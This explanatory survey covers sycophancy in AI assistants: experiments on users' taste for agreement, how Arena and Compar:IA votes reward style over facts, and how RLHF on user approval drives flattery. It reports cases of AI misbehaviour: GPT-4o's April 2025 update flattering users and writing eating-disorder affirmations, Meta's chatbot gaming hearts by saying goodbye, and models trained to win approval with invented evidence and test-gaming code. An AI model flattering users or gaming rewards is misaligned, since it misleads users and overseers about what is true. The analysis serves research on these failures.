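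### Separating a taste for agreement from a wish for accuracy

When users don't know the truth, a preference for agreement can come from a wish for accuracy. Suppose a user is 70% sure of her answer to a question with two options, and she knows that the assistant is right 80% of the time, independently of her. If it agrees with her, the chance that it is right is

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%.

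If it disagrees, the chance that it is right is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

Even a user who cares only about accuracy should give a higher rating to the answer that agrees with her. The same logic could explain why people in the political experiments thought a chatbot that validated their views was unbiased. If they were confident in those views, they would take agreement as a sign that the chatbot was reliable.

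A user who likes agreement because she takes it for accuracy might change her mind on learning the truth, but better fact-checking tools would do little to change which assistant she prefers if she likes agreement for its own sake.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that could tell these users apart. They planned to recruit 800 Americans in May 2026. Each would answer 40 multiple-choice questions, either on English and mathematics or on social and political facts that people often get wrong. On 30 of the questions, respondents would then see an AI's answer, say how likely it was to be right, and rate it from zero to five stars. The researchers designed the incentives so that people would rate highly the kind of answer they would really want from an assistant.

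The experiment randomly varies whether the AI agrees with the respondent and whether it is right, using the probabilities below. One group of respondents gets an AI that often repeats their mistakes, and another gets one that does so less often.

| | More agreeable AI | Less agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent right, AI agrees | 75% | 75% |
| Respondent right, AI gives a wrong answer | 25% | 25% |
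| Respondent wrong, AI repeats the mistake | 45% | 25% |
| Respondent wrong, AI gives the right answer | 44% | 47% |
| Respondent wrong, AI makes a different mistake | 11% | 28% |

The two AIs are almost equally accurate, so any difference in how people respond to them should come from agreement. The wording of the explanations also doesn't vary systematically with agreement or correctness, so tone doesn't confound the comparison.

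The most useful feature of the design is that half of the respondents learn the correct answer before they rate the AI, and half learn it after. Ratings from people who don't yet know the answer reflect both a liking for agreement and beliefs about who is right, as do most ratings of real assistants. Telling people the answer first removes the second influence. If people who know they were wrong still give more stars to an AI that repeated their mistake than to one that made a different mistake, they must value the agreement itself, because both answers were equally false.

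The researchers also planned to examine how these ratings vary between respondents, since an average that shows no difference could hide opposite preferences. For the last ten questions, respondents would predict their own scores and then answer without the AI, to test whether an agreeable AI leaves people with a false idea of how much they know.

The registration contains one hint about the outcome. It justifies the sample size by citing a pilot in which the smallest effect was 0.62 standard deviations, for the difference in ratings between wrong answers that agreed with the respondent and wrong answers that didn't. That would be a large effect, but the registration doesn't give its direction. People might have given more stars to wrong answers that matched their own because they thought those answers were right, or fewer because the AI had failed to correct their mistake.

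## What votes on public comparison sites measure

Few people ask enough questions to tell two good models apart, but a public voting site can collect millions of comparisons. The best-known site is Arena, now a company, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. Its rankings show which models voters prefer, so they show which models are more accurate only if voters reward accuracy.

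### From a vote to a rating

In each comparison on Arena, which the site calls a battle, a visitor types any question and sees two answers side by side, without the models' names. She can continue the conversation before voting for the answer she prefers, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site then names the models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked people to choose between two answers rather than score each one because it is hard to get many different people to score by the same standard.

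Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. The site instead gives each model a Bradley-Terry rating, R, and predicts votes from the gap between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A is rated 50 points above model B, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%, of the votes that pick a winner. With a 100-point lead it should win 64%, and with a 400-point lead it should win ten votes for every one it loses.

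Because rating gaps add up, the formula can also compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 50 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 70% of the time. This assumes that voters' preferences fall into a single order. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, their ratings depend on how many visitors ask for each.

Differences in accuracy can look very small on this scale. In the earlier example, one model was right 90% of the time and the other 85%. When voters picked the right answer 70% of the time, the better model won 51% of the votes, which is a lead of 7 points on the scale. If voters had always recognised the right answer, its lead would still have been only 17 points.

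Chiang and colleagues checked the votes on 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model. Graduate students judged the same answers without knowing which model had produced each one, spending three to five minutes on each battle and checking facts with a search engine. Users agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

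GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the users' votes against the weakest opponent, and 87% to 89% of the experts'. Users' mistakes narrowed its lead but still left it far ahead. Mistakes of the same size could easily decide which of two nearly equal models ranks higher, if they tended to favour one of them.

### Taking style out of the rating

In August 2024, the site's researchers tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters were responding to long and heavily formatted answers. Their solution, called style control, adds a term to the same model:

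P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × s).

Here β is a model's rating before conversion to the 400-point scale, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the sum into a probability. In the new term, s is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The regression estimates γ and the ratings together, and it can separate them because each model's answers vary in style. For example, if models win more often when their answers are longer than usual, γ is positive.

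Suppose A and B are equally good, but B's answers are usually longer, and the extra length adds 0.2 to B's side of the sum. B will win 55% of the votes, and the raw ranking will put it 35 points ahead. Style control attributes those 35 points to length and rates the two models equal.

Li and colleagues controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists. They measured the difference in length relative to the length of the two answers, so 20 extra words count far more between two short answers than between two long ones. Of the four features, length had the largest effect on votes. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

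In 2025, Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using an AI model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. On average, neutral answers lost to answers of every tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

The same approach can correct for any bias that the site can measure. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the company found two more biases in a new kind of battle that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term to correct for each bias, but none of these terms measures whether an answer is true or whether it agrees with the user.

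Style control can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better. If voters prefer it because it is right, adjusting for length removes some of the credit it deserves.

### Votes and general capability

If style is mostly a distraction, adjusting for it should bring a ranking closer to the results of tests that don't depend on votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) checked this with data from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. They analysed about 137,000 French-language votes that picked a winner, covering 116 models. They measured only the text that each voter could see when voting, and added terms for formatting, length and language to the Bradley-Terry model. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

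Bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. When an answer used one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, its odds of winning were 11% higher, other measured features being equal. That would turn an even chance of winning into a 52.6% chance. The odds were 17% higher for the same difference in vocabulary, measured by how many different words appear in each short stretch of text, and 8% higher for length.

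These effects are small, but if bold text really sways voters, an average difference of half a standard deviation in its use would shift the vote by about 1.3 percentage points, more than the 90% model's one-point advantage over the 85% model.

Bold text was much less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. When Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed formatting alone, the same difference in bold was associated with 30% higher odds of winning if the user voted after one question, and 7% higher odds if the user had asked at least two. When they also accounted for length and language, the figures were 16% and 3%. The figures for vocabulary were nearly the same in shorter and longer conversations.

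Voters who have longer conversations see more of each model and may rely less on how an answer looks. But they may also differ from other voters because they chose to continue. They may have different questions, or may have found the first answers hard to tell apart. Only 11% of the votes came from longer conversations, so the ranking mostly reflects votes cast after a single exchange.

The link with bold text was positive in all 14 subjects studied. It was strongest in politics, law and health, where users can rarely check an answer themselves. However, the estimates for some smaller subjects are too imprecise for the ranking to mean much.

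Adjusting for style changed the ranking substantially. On the live site in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The adjusted ranking looks more believable to anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to be among the best, but matching that expectation doesn't show that the ranking is more accurate.

The researchers therefore compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests. For the 38 models in both, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

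| Compar:IA ranking | Correlation with the capability index |
|---|---|
| Raw votes | 0.72 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.70 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.72 means that roughly three out of four pairs of models would be in the same order on both lists. That is much better than chance, although many of those pairs consist of a strong model and a weak one, which are easy to tell apart.

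Adjusting the ranking for formatting didn't improve the match. The results were similar for six narrower tests, including graduate-level science questions and programming. None of the differences between the raw and adjusted rankings was statistically clear. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium weren't among the 38 models, so the comparison can't show whether the largest changes were right.

The most likely reason is that better models also format their answers more. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, though voters' preference for formatting could also explain part of this. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right. If a model ranks high on both, readers can at least tell that its position isn't due to formatting.

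### Votes and factual accuracy

A model can be good at mathematics and programming and still get many ordinary facts wrong. In July 2026, Arena published a comparison of its users' votes with the factual accuracy of the models' answers. It took a random sample of battles and used AI to split each answer into claims. It kept claims that could be checked on the web, such as the age of the US president, and dropped opinions and fiction. AI search agents then looked up each remaining claim and estimated the probability that it was true.

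| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles sampled | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

Text Arena is the main site for written questions. In Search Arena, the models can search the web, which seems to have helped only a little. However, Arena automatically sends Search Arena the questions that need the web, so the two sites get different questions.

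Even if 87% of claims are accurate, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim, assuming errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the true share is likely lower.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference ratings and their factuality ratings, and described the two as "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models generally rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

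More worryingly, nearly every company's models have become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's flagships had stayed about the same for a year, and Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. All of these companies have released new models since July, so their ranking may have changed.

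**Combining votes with facts.** Arena now offers an optional ranking that counts both. It treats each sampled battle as having two results, one from the human vote and one from the fact check, and finds the ratings that minimise

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the fact checks),

with a small technical correction. The weight w is 25%. With only two models, this amounts to averaging their results in a ratio of three to one. Suppose a model wins 56% of the votes but only 35% of the fact checks. Its combined share is 0.75 × 56% + 0.25 × 35% = 50.75%, so it stays just ahead, although its lead shrinks from 42 points to 5.

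Arena says that with accuracy weighted at 25%, models that aren't factual will be essentially unable to rank first. That is probably true when the leading models are close together, but a model with a large enough lead in votes could still rank first despite poor accuracy. The 25% weight is a judgement about how much accuracy should count, and someone asking about drug doses might reasonably want a higher one.

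The result of a fact check depends on whether both answers make checkable claims.

| Checkable claims | Result of the fact check |
|---|---|
| Both answers make some | The answer with the higher average probability of truth wins, and a larger gap counts for more |
| Only one does, and they are true overall | Tie |
| Only one does, and they are false overall | The answer with the false claims loses |
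| Neither does | No result, but the human vote still counts |

A model therefore never loses a fact check by saying nothing. Arena relies on votes to penalise uninformative answers, because voters dislike them. Using the average also favours short answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a helpful answer that is 90% true losing to one that is entirely true but says very little. Arena calls its checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason not to rank by factuality alone.

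A claim can be true and still leave out what matters. In the earlier example of the woman taking lisinopril, the first assistant's claim that a week of ibuprofen is fine for most adults would probably pass an automated fact check, and so would the second assistant's warning. The two answers would score about the same, although only the second is safe advice for her.

Checking answers against the web also requires the web to be correct and up to date. Arena's help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information. The tower has been 330 metres tall since it gained a new antenna in 2022, but many older pages still say 324. A person presumably wrote that example, but a search agent could make the same mistake.

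Arena adjusts the agents' estimates using a set of claims it has already verified as true or false, so the overall figure of 87% may be about right. The agents may still be unable to tell which claims are false, just as a well-calibrated user may be unable to pick out the errors. If the agents often miss the same false claims that the models make, the check will overstate those models' accuracy. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Looking up a fact leaves less room for this bias than choosing between two answers, but an agent still has to decide which sources to trust.

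### Why votes can track capability but not facts

Votes seem to track general capability fairly well and factual accuracy poorly. The two results come from different sites, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, since the raw rankings of Compar:IA and Arena correlate at 0.79 across the 49 models they share.

A better explanation is that the two comparisons measure accuracy on different questions. Standard tests require every model to attempt the same hard problems, which have known answers. The fact check covers only the claims each model makes, so a weak but cautious model can do well by sticking to safe statements, while a stronger model may offer more names, dates and figures and get more of them wrong. Voters can often see that the stronger model's answer is more complete, but they usually can't tell which of the extra details are false.

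Voters can also see when a program fails or a model ignores half of their instructions, but few will look up ten claims before voting.

A large gap in votes is a useful sign that one model is more capable, but a small gap between two leading models is very weak evidence of which one gets more facts right.

### Citations that don't support the claim

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how voters respond to citations, using more than 12,000 votes on 13 models that could search the web. Voters preferred answers with more citations, which should make facts easier to check. They also preferred longer answers, though only about half as strongly when they wanted a simple fact.

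For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI model to compare each claim with the web page cited for it. They then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with users' votes for a response, where zero means no association. The estimate was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with votes.

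Voters favored answers with irrelevant citations about as much as answers with relevant ones. This fits the earlier observation that few people assess a chatbot's sources, but it doesn't prove that the irrelevant citations themselves won votes, because answers with many citations may also be more thorough. The "irrelevant" category also included both unrelated pages and pages loosely related to the claim. The votes weren't random, since three experts who judged 100 of the battles agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

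In a separate test, Miroyan and colleagues compared answers from a model that could search with answers from the same model without search, and hid the citations. Voters had no clear preference overall, but for factual questions they preferred the answers based on a search. They may have recognised better information, or they may have liked the precise dates and statistics that such answers tend to contain.

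### Careless and dishonest voters

Some voters may click without reading. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) replaced 10% of 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena with random ones and recalculated the ranking. Of three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five, and one didn't move.

Random votes pull every model's win rate towards 50%, so they shouldn't favour any model on average. If a tenth of the votes were random, a model that would otherwise win 57% of its battles would win about 56%. The changes in rank came from chance, because the 64 models had only about 1,700 battles each and many had similar scores. A ranking based on far more votes should change less.

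Dishonest votes are a bigger problem because they bias the results in the same direction, and collecting more votes doesn't remove that bias. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to a chosen model, each of the three models they tested rose at least four places. Hiding the models' names offers little protection because someone with access to a model can calculate how likely it was to produce a given answer. The researchers' simple method recognised the model's own answers at least 91% of the time. In October 2024 they also got a program past the live site's defences and used it to cast 100 votes, all ties to avoid distorting the results.

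Bad votes are hard to remove because honest people also disagree with each other, so a site that discarded every unusual vote would lose many sincere ones. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students were conscientious, had unlimited time and judged reasoning, organisation and other qualities separately, but their agreement was still low.

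Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and so competes with free voting, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Chiang and colleagues and Miroyan and colleagues both found far less disagreement, and I put little weight on the figure. Surge AI's examples are more useful. In one, a voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has little more than half the area, which anyone could work out with a calculator.

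### Choosing the variant that voters like

Companies can also adapt their models to voters' preferences. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the public version was different from the one it had entered on Arena. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version to the ranking, published more than 2,000 of the battles and changed its rules. The customised version dropped in the ranking when Arena later adjusted for style, tone and emojis.

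A company can get a similar effect without deliberately tuning a model, by entering several variants and keeping the one with the highest score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked anonymous models on the site from January to March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the launch of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The site published scores only for models that companies released. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

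Choosing the highest score exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are identical, because some will score higher by chance. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. That 17-point gap is as large as the lead perfect judges would give the 90% model over the 85% model.

Arena correctly replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. But the margins don't help a reader who looks only at the ranking, and a company that keeps the higher score still benefits.

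The two sides disagree mostly about how large that benefit is. Based on a simulation, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. If only luck is involved, a rough calculation gives a result close to Arena's. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high.

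This advantage disappears as new people vote. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena promised to label its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. It also said any company could test as many variants as the site had room for.

But a company's variants usually aren't identical. If voters really prefer one of them, its lead will last as new votes arrive. Arena sees this as a benefit of testing, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." That is a fair defence when voters prefer a variant because it writes better code, but a poor one when they prefer it for its emojis. Arena later found that preference and factuality are only weakly related, which suggests that a company could repeatedly choose the voters' favourite without making its models much more accurate.

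Singh and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn what the site rewards. As they raised the site's share of the training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the same training would raise a model's rating among human voters, but it does show that a model can get much better at pleasing one kind of judge with little improvement on other tasks.

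## What happened when user approval steered deployed assistants

Users can change a model's rank by voting on a public site, and they can change the model itself if the company that makes it trains on their ratings. OpenAI and Meta have both trained assistants on ordinary users' reactions and published accounts of what happened.

### How ratings become behaviour

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers or mark single answers as good or bad. The company then trains a *reward model*, such as the preference model Anthropic used for Claude 2, to predict those judgements. Finally, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People take part only in the first step, so their tastes influence answers that none of them rated.

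The last step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer y to a prompt x as follows:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z.

Here r is the reward model's score, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is the strength of the training. The more heavily the company penalises the assistant for drifting from its original behaviour, the smaller β is.

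In an invented example, users state a false belief and the assistant initially endorses it in 30% of its answers. Raters comparing an endorsing answer with a correcting one choose the endorsing one 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these choices would score endorsing answers higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

| Strength of training (β) | Answers that endorse the false belief |
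|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters favoured the answer endorsing the false belief by only 55 to 45, but after strong training the assistant endorses that belief nearly every time. This happens because training reinforces whichever answer scores higher instead of reproducing the raters' split.

The same process can reduce sycophancy. If raters had chosen the *correcting* answer 55% of the time, training at β = 10 would have cut endorsement from 30% to about 5%. Training has little effect when the assistant almost never endorses the belief to begin with. At β = 10, a rate of one answer in 1,000 would rise only to about seven in 1,000, so the risk is fairly small on questions the assistant already answers correctly almost every time.

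Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, a reward model trained on their votes can favour correction on average. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but is so bad in the tenth that it wins only 1%. The gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers depends on the average log-odds, 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.28. This is negative, so light training against this reward model would make the assistant agree less often.

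Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

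The researchers then had an assistant write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and rarer on the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also means that reward models scored truthful answers higher on most prompts.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who believes a mistake will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are a riskier source of training data than paid raters, because the person who presses the button usually wrote the question.

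They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would exactly cancel the raters' preference. A company would first need a reliable way to detect such answers, which is hard when an assistant expresses agreement only by leaving things out.

### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can hold a finger on an answer and give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts for training. The researchers built a reward model from a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the rate of hearts in live tests.

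They then trained three versions of an assistant, with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with the first version | – | −4% | −16% |
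| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts learnt to get them by saying goodbye instead of by having good conversations. It began ending conversations for no reason, and sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

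Otherwise, the main change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. The 16% drop in the helpfulness score doesn't show that the assistant became less accurate, because that score comes from another reward model, trained on the judgements of expert raters.

Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. Hearts were also concentrated in certain uses, such as emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Few people would send one for a warning about ibuprofen. A company that trains on hearts therefore adjusts everyone's assistant to the tastes of the few people who send them.

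Han and colleagues discovered that the chatbot kept saying goodbye by reading its answers and counting how often one word appeared. They admit that reading samples doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes. A tendency to agree with users' mistakes would have been harder to spot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI missed that kind of change when it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. People soon noticed that the model was flattering them. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, recalls that if someone asked about a risky business idea, it would find a way to tell them they were right. In a more alarming example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

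On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

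To see how this could happen, suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but 0.5 points lower on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.02. Training can amplify even this tiny lead in the way Shapira and colleagues describe.

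Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests. The results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the model, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this decision was "the wrong call".

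User approval therefore influenced the update both in training and in the decision to release it. Thumbs-up ratings are a poor test of a model that has learnt to earn them. Meta would have the same problem if it chose models by their predicted hearts, so Han and colleagues recommend using that score only alongside other checks, including factuality.

Users liked the update in the test but complained about it after release, possibly because a thumbs-up rates a single answer. A user may enjoy one compliment but start to doubt the praise after getting ten in a row or seeing strangers get the same ones. OpenAI said in its first account that it had failed to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which gives this explanation some support. It may also be that most users liked the update and a minority complained loudly.

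OpenAI's accounts include no figures from the A/B test and no results from removing each change separately, so the role of thumbs-up data is OpenAI's best guess, though a plausible one given what happened at Meta. Raphaël Raux, who studied the parenting chatbot Dewey, told LaMontagne that developers are not very open about how they adjust sycophancy.

### The protest when GPT-4o disappeared

A few months later, in August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after an overwhelming number of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

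*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected users' comments in English and Japanese. One person wrote that the removal of GPT-4o "feels like losing a companion". Another complained that the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself".

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed practical dependence on it, including 6% that expressed both. Many users also objected to losing the choice. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Of these, 15% concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o, another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company, and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

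The model that users demanded back in August was not the update that users had rejected in April. OpenAI had already withdrawn that update and restored a version it described as "more balanced". News reports still described GPT-4o as a people-pleaser, so many of the protesters probably wanted an agreeable model, though not necessarily one as agreeable as the April update. They may also have been different people from those who complained in April. Posts under a hashtag can't show what share of users agreed with them.

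Together, the two episodes are consistent with the experiments in which approval rises with agreeableness and then levels off near the default. They don't prove that pattern, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than agreeableness.

The protest affected later models. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a revised personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

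The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because most users couldn't choose it. If 5% of users had paid subscriptions, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Even so, most people who could have gone back to GPT-4o apparently didn't on any given day.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Users can notice flattery, as they did within a few days in April 2025. It is much harder for them to notice that a model has become better at defending wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two small models of the time to test whether training on human approval has this effect.

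One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. A separate model wrote programs. Its reward depended only on whether each program passed its two easiest tests, because people who checked programs mostly relied on a few simple tests.

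People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about passages and had three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Passages, reward from judged arguments | Passages, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
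|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. After training, the first model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and backed them with invented evidence that looked more convincing. The second wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' tests but failed others. In one example, a program passed all of a judge's tests but only 27% of the full set. Before this training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

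Later work has considerably weakened these results as evidence that training on approval teaches models to mislead people. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to be right.

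The three researchers repeated the training with votes from Chatbot Arena, this time giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passages.

They didn't repeat the part with human judges or rerun the other two experiments. The programming experiment had a similar but milder fault, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of their design, because real raters often can't check everything.

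That reply is partly convincing, but their paper doesn't mention that the *model* was missing most of the passage. The study still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model that can get approval only by sounding right. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when the model can also get approval by being right. As models answer more questions correctly, the remaining danger is probably greatest on questions where neither the model nor its raters can find the right answer.

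### When the reward model exaggerates people's tastes

Reward models may be partly to blame for flattering or badly written answers, because they don't always predict people's judgements correctly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores with people's judgements. The study looked at length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each of these five features, the researchers took answers to 100 questions and had a model rewrite them with more of that feature. Three people judged each pair of answers, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

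Overall, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, mainly because they favored both much more than people did. For lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time.

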